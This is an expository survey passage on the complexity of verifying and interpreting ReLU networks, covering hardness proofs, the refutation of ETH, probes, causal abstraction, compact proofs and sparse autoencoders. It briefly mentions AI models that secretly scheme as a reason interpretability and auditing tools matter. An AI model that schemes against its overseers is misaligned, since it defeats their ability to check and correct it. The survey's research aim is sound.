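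Froese and colleagues base their proof on the problem of choosing one person from each of k tables so that everyone chosen knows everyone else. They build a network with just one input per table and give each person a number, chosen so that no two pairs of people have the same sum. A neuron that reads only the sum of two inputs can then respond to one particular pair. The network's maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if a suitable group exists, and at least 1 lower if it doesn't. For three tables, the maximum is 6 if the group exists and at most 5 otherwise.

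Approximating a ReLU network's maximum output within any fixed factor is also NP-hard, so accepting a rough answer doesn't help in general. But some exact questions are easier, such as whether a single hidden layer ever gives the same outputs for two different inputs. For inputs of dimension d, answering this takes (d + 1)^d times a fixed power of the number of neurons. That makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable, although Froese and colleagues show that deeper networks lose this advantage.

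### Finding the smallest circuit

Finding a circuit can be NP-hard even when it has to explain only one prediction. Suppose we replace each junction in the museum network with a first-layer neuron that outputs 1 on the input being explained. Every corridor neuron then outputs 0, and the network outputs "yes". If we then delete some of the first-layer neurons, the output stays "yes" as long as each corridor neuron still receives a 1 from at least one end. The smallest set of first-layer neurons that preserves the output is therefore the smallest set of guards.

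Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied circuit finding systematically in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) and proved that many versions of the problem are intractable.

A program can quickly find a working circuit in which every neuron is needed, but that circuit may be far from the smallest. The program deletes neurons one at a time, restoring any whose loss changes the answer, until it can't delete any more. With N neurons, this takes at most about N² runs of the network. Suppose a circuit works only if it keeps either one central neuron or all 100 outer ones. If the program deletes the central neuron first, it must keep all 100 outer ones, although the central neuron alone would have been enough.

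This is often an acceptable compromise. Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 neurons in Llama by estimating each neuron's importance. A smaller circuit might exist, but that wouldn't make theirs wrong. However, researchers can't easily guarantee that a circuit matches the network on every input, because that is a verification problem.

### The refuted hypothesis

NP-hardness rules out fast algorithms if P and NP differ, but it doesn't establish how slow the best algorithm must be. To establish that, researchers often use the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. According to ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

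On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that disproves this. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch, its running time is roughly

2^(C × n × log log n / √log n)

for some constant C. The exponent still grows almost in proportion to n, but the ratio between them slowly falls to zero, which ETH said was impossible. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another such algorithm, which one of the company's Claude models discovered.

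For ReLU networks, the main results affected are the lower bounds of Froese and colleagues, who used ETH to show that listing the regions is essentially the best possible method. Under ETH, the exponent of n in the running time would have to grow in proportion to the number of inputs, or to the number of layers when the number of inputs is fixed. They proved similar bounds for finding a network's steepest slope. All these bounds may still be true, but their proofs rely on a hypothesis that is no longer credible.

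| Claim about ReLU networks | Assumption behind it | Position since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No fast algorithm always answers the NP-hard questions | P ≠ NP | Unchanged |
| Random noise in the weights doesn't make verification fast | No fast randomised algorithms for all of NP | Unchanged |
| Verification isn't fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs | FPT ≠ W[1] | Still plausible, but ETH no longer supports it |
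| Listing the regions is essentially the best method | ETH | Unsupported unless another assumption replaces ETH |

The assumption that FPT differs from W[1] has lost one argument in its favour, because ETH implied it, but nobody has shown that the new algorithms contradict it. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) uses the assumption to recover many bounds that once relied on ETH.

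Molter also describes a new hypothesis from Stefan Szeider about a version of the table problem with k tables of k people. The hypothesis implies that finding k people who all know one another takes time with an exponent that grows in proportion to k. Froese and colleagues' network has one input for each of those k people, so the hypothesis should restore their bound for the number of inputs too. Neither paper states this, but it seems to follow from combining them.

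Another possible replacement for ETH is the older Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out exponents such as n^0.99 but allows the slightly smaller savings of the new algorithms. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show that a bound proved from ETH usually still holds under this hypothesis, with a slightly smaller exponent. Soltanalian's network has four neurons per clause, so their result implies that, if the hypothesis is true, no exact verifier could handle every network with N neurons in 2^(N^0.99) steps, a number that is already infeasible for large networks.

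These substitutes deserve less confidence than P ≠ NP. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch argues that a fast algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP. He considers this better evidence for P ≠ NP than many people's failure to find such an algorithm, and he sees no comparable argument for some popular conjectures about exact running times. ETH was disproved after 27 years, and the hypothesis about k tables is only weeks old.

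None of this makes ReLU networks easier to verify in practice. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

### Are trained networks this hard?

A worst-case theorem guarantees that any given fast algorithm fails on some networks. But people don't train networks to encode logic puzzles or museums, and a network that performs a useful task may have a regular structure that a program can exploit. Yip and colleagues exploited such structure in a network that performs modular addition, using the arrangement of its neurons to bound its error on every sum.

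Verification programs can also handle networks with far too many conceivable patterns to check one by one. Katz and colleagues published their hardness proof together with a verifier, Reluplex, which they used to check safety rules for aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons each, and so 2^300 conceivable patterns. Later verifiers have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, usually for small changes to a single picture. If such a change can switch only 20 neurons on or off, there are at most about a million patterns to consider, however many neurons the network has.

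Soltanalian notes that verifiers continue to improve in competitions, but that difficulty still varies widely between benchmarks. An exact optimisation program also solved 18 of his own constructions, which had 72 to 188 neurons. These were small cases, though. The underlying puzzles had at most seven variables, so trying every combination would take at most 128 attempts.

The same programs can supply some exact explanations. To check whether a set of inputs fixes a prediction, a verifier holds those inputs constant and searches for values of the others that change the prediction. This is realistic for small networks and narrow ranges of inputs, but much less so for questions about everything a large network might do, because far more neurons can switch on or off. The theorems give good reason not to expect one program to answer every such question exactly, but they don't predict how long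 a particular trained network will take to check.

### Does any theorem single out ReLU?

The hardness results are about ReLU networks, but the same constructions work with other activation functions. GELU never differs from ReLU by more than about 0.17. If we multiply all the weights and biases going into the 3-SAT network's hidden neurons by 10m, replace ReLU with GELU, and divide the outgoing weights by 10m, the network's output changes by at most about 0.05. The maximum output still differs by ⅓ between puzzles with and without solutions, so a fast verifier for GELU networks would solve 3-SAT too. The argument also works for softplus and other smooth functions that approximate ReLU in this way.

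Exact verification may even be easier for ReLU networks than for smooth ones. Once the activation pattern of a ReLU network is fixed, a program only has to check linear formulas, which is why the problem is in NP, and smooth networks have no such shortcut. In 2023, Isac, Zohar and colleagues showed that for some smooth activation functions, the question of whether any algorithm can always verify a network, however long it takes, is equivalent to a problem about the exponential function that Alfred Tarski had posed decades earlier and that was then still open.

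Models without neurons have the same difficulty. A decision tree with three questions can check one clause of a 3-SAT puzzle and output 1 if the clause is true. If a model adds up the outputs of m such trees, as gradient-boosted trees do, finding out whether the total can reach m is NP-hard, even though each tree is easy to read. With only three trees of 100 endpoints each, a program could check all one million combinations. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines when programs can explain such combined models efficiently and when they can't.

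In all these hard cases, many simple parts interact through shared inputs. Limiting how the parts interact can help even if the activation function is still ReLU. For general ReLU networks, finding the steepest slope the function has at any input is NP-hard. Froese and colleagues give a fast algorithm for input-convex networks, whose weights can produce only bowl-shaped functions. Such a function can't have a peak, so these networks couldn't reproduce even the ridge in the two-neuron exclusive-or network.

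## Does an explanation have to be simpler than the model?

An explanation involves three things that can each be simple or complicated. The first is the tool, which may use a search program or a set of trained parameters. The second is the object the tool produces, such as a circuit, a decision tree or a list of weights. The third is the statement about the network that a person reads, which is often a single sentence summarising the object.

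| Method | Machinery | Object | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting an image network as a decision tree | A short conversion program | A tree with over a billion weights on each path | None that anyone could read |
| Verification | A large search program | "Safe", or an input that breaks the rule | "No slight change to this picture alters its label" |
| Reverse-engineering modular addition | Months of human work | Formulas for several hundred neurons | "The network adds by rotating around circles" |

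The statement has to be simple enough to read, and the object has to be simple enough for people to use or a program to check. It is much less clear that the machinery that produces them must be simple, since a huge program can produce a one-word answer and a short one can produce an unreadable tree.

The clearest defence of complex interpretability tools concerns probes, small models that researchers train to predict a property from another model's activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) advises researchers to use the most accurate probe they can, "even if it is more complex". The paper compares probes with one another, not with the network, but nothing in its argument limits a probe to the network's size.

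### The case for simplicity

People can keep only a few things in mind at once. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) puts the limit at about seven and gives it as a reason to prefer models with few variables. But the limit applies to what someone considers at one time, so a large object can still be useful if people can study it in pieces.

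Lee Sharkey, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, described one way to do this in the podcast episode *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*. The method splits a network's parameters into components that add up to the original parameters, so the full set is no smaller than the network. But training also rewards making each component simple and using as few as possible on any one input. If simplicity weren't rewarded, a single component containing the whole network would meet the other two conditions. Sharkey's team measures simplicity by rank, roughly the number of separate directions in which a table of weights can pass information. Sharkey says they aren't fully happy with this measure.

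Dividing an explanation into pieces doesn't guarantee that people can read it, and a test of faithfulness may not reveal when they can't. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) scores explanations by how well one can predict a model's outputs from them. It acknowledges that an explanation spread over forty features could score well and still be useless to a practitioner.

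Rudin also argues that "explanations must be wrong." If an explanation matched everything the model computes, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users may not know when.

An explanation can match every one of a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. Suppose a model uses people's age and criminal record to predict whether they will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin discusses, so a rule based on race might imitate the model quite well. Someone who took the rule as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the model used race.

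The dilemma is a strong objection to the kind of explanation Rudin has in mind, a second model that imitates the first. It is weaker against explanations in general, because the same function can have both a long and a short description. For example, "fold the interval in half twenty times" describes the same function as a list of about a million linear formulas. Rudin could reply that anyone who has the short description should use it and discard the network. That is sometimes right, but people may have to analyse the network to find the short description.

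A statement can also be exactly true without being complete. For example, the loan model that required 2 × job + savings + guarantor to be at least 3 never approves an applicant without a job. This statement holds for every applicant, even though it leaves out most of the model.

Some philosophers of science go further and defend explanations that contain falsehoods. The textbook explanation of why halving a gas's volume doubles its pressure assumes that the molecules never collide, which is false. In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens argues that readers learn something true from this assumption, which is that collisions make no difference to the law. Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that a falsehood can help people understand something if it is close enough to the truth for their purpose.

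Nanda and colleagues' formulas for modular addition are a good example. They only approximated the neurons, but replacing the neurons with them didn't change the network's accuracy. This defence requires a test like theirs, because researchers can't assume that whatever a formula leaves out is noise. Yip and colleagues found part of the mechanism in what another formula had left unexplained.

A complicated tool may also need its own interpreter, which may need another. Rudin points out that someone who adds an explanation model to a black box has two models to troubleshoot. *Interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* recommends trusting tools roughly in inverse proportion to their complexity, but says that validation matters more. People trust AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, because researchers have checked its predictions against known answers.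 Nobody has known answers to the highest-stakes questions about AI models, such as whether a model is secretly scheming, so the post uses complexity as a rough guide to how much to distrust a tool.

A commenter on the post replies that being able to test a claim matters more than having a simple tool behind it. The commenter had used the simplest possible tool, reading the weights of a small transformer directly, and concluded that the model had learned the grammar of quotation marks and of brackets. A few test sentences showed that both conclusions were wrong. For example, the model attended to the most recent bracket without tracking how deeply the brackets were nested.

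The regress therefore stops wherever people can test a claim without relying on the tool. Anyone can check whether a placement of museum guards covers every corridor, no matter how complicated the program that found it is. This doesn't help with claims nobody can test, which the commenter concedes may include claims about scheming.

### When the probe supplies the answer

A powerful tool may also solve the problem itself, leading researchers to wrongly credit the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested for this using ELMo, a 2018 language model that represents each word in a sentence as a list of 1,024 numbers. The probes predicted each word's part of speech from these numbers, choosing from 45 tags.

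Hewitt and Liang then created a control task by assigning each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always be tagged as a preposition, for example. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
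|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 ReLU neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden neurons beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on real tags but by 21.6 points on random ones. It could have got most of the real tags right by memorising words too, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence that ELMo sorts words by grammar. Reducing the hidden layer to ten neurons made memorising harder and barely lowered accuracy on the real tags. But even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, so using a simple probe reduces memorisation but doesn't eliminate it.

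Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea that a probe can be too good. They think a probe should measure how much information the activations R contain about a property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before looking at the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty after, both in bits. The information is the difference between them. A probe can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, so it can only underestimate the information. Suppose there are two equally common tags and the activations determine which one is right, so the true information is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the right tag a probability of 80% leaves −log₂(0.8) = 0.32 bits of uncertainty, so its estimate is 0.68 bits. A probe that always gives the right tag a probability of 99% leaves about 0.01 bits, so its estimate of 0.99 bits is closer to the true value, whatever the probe's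 size.

This is correct about information, but researchers often want to know about something else. Pimentel and colleagues show that if every sentence produces different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. A network that had analysed the grammar would therefore get the same score as one that had only stored the words. They accept this and say it casts doubt on whether probing for such properties is well founded. They also call for a more formal definition of how easy a property is to extract. Limiting the probe's size is a crude way to measure ease of extraction.

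One weakness of control tasks is that they assume success on random tags comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its prompt-based probe got 74.48% of random tags right, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. If the activations make each word easy to recognise, they also make its tag easier to memorise. Hewitt and Liang saw signs of this in ELMo. Its first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on real tags than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because words were easier to identify from the first layer.

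Researchers still use such controls, and a good control has to rule out the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

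According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the property. But a network can encode a property without using it. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Causal abstraction is a framework for this kind of experiment. A researcher proposes an algorithm and tests whether changing something inside the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm. For example, a model might read that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and have to name the recipient, Juana. One possible algorithm uses a single variable to record whether the giver was mentioned first or second, then names the other person. The researcher runs the network on two sentences,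 copies the activations that supposedly hold this variable from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

The variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the activations into a new list of numbers. They swap some of these numbers between runs and convert the result back into activations. Most researchers allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

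Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm that solves it. They assume that one could list the possible inputs, that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer has activations that lead to each possible output, and that the network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps. Under these assumptions, an unrestricted map can identify the input from the activations, look up the value that the algorithm's variable should have and, after a swap, choose activations that produce the required answer. The map then carries out the algorithm itself, so we can't learn how the network works from a perfect match.

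Their experiments showed that training can find such maps. They used the giving task with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a non-linear map of eight layers, the match was almost perfect even for untrained models with random weights. They could also align the two smallest models with the algorithm, although these models never learned the task. The match for these two was less accurate after training than before. Linear maps gave more sensible results, in that the match for the largest model became nearly perfect only towards the end of training, roughly as the model got better at the task.

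When Sutter and colleagues trained the powerful maps on some names and tested them on others, the match was poor. The maps had apparently learned about particular names. They did work on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary split between training and test data would have missed the problem. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a map will work on new inputs, so a large tool that passes a demanding test of this kind is more credible than the theorem alone might suggest.

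Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. Allowing only linear maps could hide real mechanisms, and some small recurrent networks do use non-linear mechanisms. However, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable non-linearly.

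Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect anything. Let g be this neuron's value, −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman". Let n be another neuron's value, −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and suppose the model writes "is" when n is negative and "are" when it is positive. A linear map can replace g and n with their sum and difference.

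| Sentence | g | n | g + n | g − n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man …" | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | is |
| "The woman …" | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | is |
| "The man …", with the sum from "The woman …" | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | are |

The swap changes the verb, so gender appears to control it, although the gender neuron has no effect. The map uses one direction that distinguishes the sentences to shift the activations along another direction that changes the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such false features with linear maps in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a match under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, even with the simplest maps. The findings of a simple tool therefore still need to be tested.

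### Counting the bits

Researchers can also measure how complicated an answer is, instead of limiting the tool in advance. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender who has a list of activations and their labels and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits a probe, then whatever else the receiver needs to work out the labels. The total description length is

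bits for the probe + the sum of −log₂ p(correct label)

where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label for each item.

Suppose there are 1,000 occurrences of 800 different words, and each label is "noun" or "verb". Without a probe, the labels take 1,000 bits to encode. Now suppose one of 1,024 activations is usually above some threshold for nouns and below it for verbs. Specifying the activation takes 10 bits, and choosing among 1,024 possible thresholds takes 10 more. If the rule is right 97% of the time and assigns its guesses a probability of 97%, the labels take another 194 bits, for a total of 214.

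If every word has a random label instead, no such rule exists. The sender can transmit a table with one bit per word, which takes 800 bits and gets every label right. The table is more accurate than the rule but almost four times as long, and the extra length shows that the probe memorized the labels rather than finding them in the model.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with this measure, using probes with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU neurons. Layer 0 of ELMo represents each word without its context.

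| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but it needed a much longer description for the random tags. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten needed a shorter description for the real tags.

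The probes started out large, but training penalised unnecessary complexity and removed most of their neurons. For layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers shrank to 55 and 35 neurons on real tags, but kept 272 and 260 on random tags. A researcher can therefore start with a large tool and measure how much of it is necessary.

The exact number of bits depends on how the sender and receiver agree to describe a probe, but the choice made little difference here. A second method, which measures how quickly the probe learns from examples instead of transmitting it, gave 96 and 515 kilobits for layer 1, compared with 85 and 470 for the first method.

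Description length measures how easily a probe can extract a property, so it can't show whether the network uses that property. It also doesn't fully separate trained networks from untrained ones. In another experiment on parts of speech, Voita and Titov randomised all of ELMo's weights above the word representations, and the description at layer 1 grew only from 209 to 273 kilobits.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

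In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) test an explanation by using it to prove something about the network. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and no ReLU layer, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs.

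The networks use a simple method. The attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the largest number usually dominates.

Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies, most of them variations on one approach. Each strategy pairs a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from a network's weights with a mathematical argument that the network can't do worse. When a program ignores some detail of the network, it has to calculate the minimum as if that detail reduced accuracy as much as possible. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

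| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat much smaller numbers as a group, with a correction for averages | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without the correction | 2 million | 34.9% |

Trying every input gives the exact accuracy, but Yip and colleagues equate it with having no understanding of how a network works. Checking only inputs with at most three different numbers takes about four million times less computation. This works because a network with a single attention layer that gets a certain set of these simpler inputs right must also get the related, more varied input right. The shortest proofs rely on the full explanation, but give much weaker guarantees of accuracy.

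The correction for averages shows how understanding can improve a guarantee without lengthening the proof. Suppose a program needs the lowest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z). Minimising f and g separately is quick, but it may use different values of y for f and g, which can't happen in the network. If g depends mostly on y, the program can move g's average for each y into f, which removes most of the error. Researchers know where to use this trick because they know which parts of the network hardly vary.

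An explanation's faithfulness also mattered, separately from the length of the proof. Some programs replaced the table that controls attention with a much simpler one. Among proofs of the same type, guarantees tended to be better for networks whose real table was closer to the simpler one. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), this use of proofs is valuable because it tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. It can also help choose between rival explanations. For networks that combine mathematical operations such as shuffles, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports that its new explanation gives shorter proofs and better guarantees than earlier explanations did.

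Compact proofs can also avoid the regress, because the guarantee is valid however someone found the explanation. An AI system that nobody can read could therefore propose the explanation, and people would need to trust only the checking program and the argument behind it. A person still cannot read a calculation with two million steps. They can read the claim that the network favours larger numbers and copies them, and the calculation shows how much accuracy one can guarantee from that claim.

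The main obstacle is noise, meaning small departures from a simple pattern. The table that controls attention is the product of four smaller tables, each of which nearly follows such a pattern. When Gross and colleagues simplified all four, the program had to allow for the small errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting limit was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, some short explanations will be correct but have no short proof.

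Larger models add a practical problem, because researchers have so far written these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the key bottleneck and explores deriving the proofs from a crosscoder, which is trained on the model's activations and is related to the sparse autoencoder.

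## What have interpretability tools as large as the model shown?

Some of the main tools for explaining language models have at least as many parameters as the models they explain. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders break activations into parts that people can label, and newer tools are language models that describe activations in English. Researchers have made useful discoveries with both. But the tools also give false or incomplete accounts, and some standard scores barely distinguish a fully trained tool from a partly random one.

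### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate overlapping features, by rewriting activations as a sum of a few dictionary entries. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe tools of this kind for Google's Gemma 3 language models. They use the formulas

f = JumpReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

where x is the list of activations, f is a much longer list with one strength for each dictionary entry, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one entry. JumpReLU turns a number into zero unless it exceeds a threshold, which training sets separately for each entry. This is ReLU with a movable cut-off, so the tool is itself very like a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

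Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the sum of the squared reconstruction errors. ‖f‖₀ is the number of entries with a strength above zero, and λ is the penalty for using each one.

The dictionary with the lowest loss may not consist of the features the model uses, though researchers hope it will. Suppose a model stores "red" as (1, 0) and "triangle" as (0, 1), so a red triangle gives (1, 1). A dictionary with those two entries rebuilds (1, 1) exactly, with a loss of 2λ. Adding an entry that points along (1, 1) reduces the loss to λ. If red triangles are common, training favours this extra entry, even if the model always handles colour and shape separately. McDougall and colleagues note that this happens in toy models, and list as an open problem whether it happens in real ones.

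The entries also come without names, so a language model usually reads passages that activate an entry and writes a description. Researchers then score the description by how well a language model can use it to predict which other passages activate the entry.

### Following a computation across layers

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model, but not how the model computed them. A transcoder imitates a step of the computation by predicting the output of a layer of neurons from its input, again using only a few entries from a large dictionary.

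Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which an entry reads from one layer and can add to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. For the third layer, for example, the strengths of the entries and the predicted output are

a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

where x₃ is the list of activations that the layer reads, E₃ holds the weights for detecting its entries, and D₁₃ holds the weights from the first layer's entries to the third layer's output. Training minimises the squared errors added up over all the layers, plus a penalty on active entries. The penalty rises with an entry's strength and then levels off, so it works roughly like a count.

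If researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, each entry's direct effect on a later one is its strength multiplied by a weight, so they can draw a graph of what contributed to a particular answer. In one example, a small 18-layer model had to finish an acronym for the fictional National Digital Analytics Group, and the prompt already supplied the N. The graph's three main paths ran from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to entries that promote their initials, and from there to the answer "DAG". "National" had little influence in the graph, perhaps because it acts mainly through the attention patterns, which the method doesn't explain.

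Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so a person has to group similar nodes and pick out the important paths.

The transcoder is also only a stand-in for the model's neurons. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's neurons with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of test cases. The test cases were harder than average because they excluded tokens that the model predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence. For the graphs, they added the transcoder's errors back in, which makes the output match the model's exactly for that prompt but doesn't guarantee that the mechanism matches. They therefore changed the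 strength of particular entries in the real model and found that the effects were generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

### How large are the tools?

A sparse autoencoder needs one set of weights to detect each dictionary entry and another to add it back in. Its total number of weights is therefore about twice the number of entries multiplied by the number of activations it reads. The smallest Gemma 3 model passes 640 numbers per token from layer to layer, and the largest passes 5,376.

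| Tool | Model it explains | Parameters in the tool | Tool's size relative to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sparse autoencoder with a million entries | Gemma 3 270M | about 1.3 billion | 5 times |
| One sparse autoencoder with a million entries | Gemma 3 27B | about 11 billion | 0.4 times |
| The whole Gemma Scope 2 release | Five sizes of Gemma 3, each in two versions (89 billion parameters in total) | over 1 trillion | at least 11 times |

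The trillion-parameter figure comes from Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which also reports that the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. Nobody would use all of these tools together, since many are alternatives for the same layer. Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much compute for the first Gemma Scope as it took to train Gemma 2 9B.

Cross-layer transcoders grow even faster. In an 18-layer model, an entry in the first layer needs one set of weights to read and 18 to write, one for each layer. With a fixed number of entries per layer, the transcoder's size grows with the square of the number of layers. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million entries. Anthropic hasn't published that model's size, so outsiders can't calculate the ratio of the transcoder's size to the model's.

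A tool's size is less of a problem for its users than these figures suggest. The Gemma Scope 2 tools are designed to have between 10 and 150 active entries at a time, so someone studying one token can ignore the rest of the dictionary. But nobody can inspect a million entries to make sure they are sound, so confidence in the tool has to come from tests.

### Do the entries come from the model?

The best test would compare the dictionary with a list of the model's true features, but nobody has such a list for a real model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore made artificial activations. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added together about 20 of them for each example. They trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on these activations, each with 3,200 entries.

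When every feature was equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the features. One had entries close to only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries for each example, recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in language, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. Missing the rare features is a serious weakness if the tool is supposed to help an auditor find something that a model rarely does.

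Working with real language models, Korznikov and colleagues fixed part of an interpretability tool at or near random values, trained the rest as usual, and compared the result with a fully trained tool.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions predict when entries are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
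| Making a targeted change to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of the partly random versions did especially well, but it was less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction that started at a right angle to a real feature could still turn until its similarity to that feature was 0.6. The weights that detect the entries were also free to learn. As the paper concludes, the comparison shows that the usual scores are too easy to achieve, but fully trained tools may still learn something about the model.

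In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the tool. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In many cases, the descriptions of the autoencoders' entries scored about as well for the random models, which had learned nothing, as for the trained ones. The scores of the trained and random versions differed more for the smallest models.

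Sparse autoencoders can score well on a random network because the network still gives each word its own consistent pattern of activations. The autoencoder can therefore learn an entry that responds only to "cat", which is very easy to describe. When each occurrence of a word was given a fresh random pattern instead, the scores fell almost to chance. In the later layers of the trained models, entries responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features, while entries from the random models stayed tied to one or a few words. The standard score doesn't measure this difference.

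### Comparisons with linear probes

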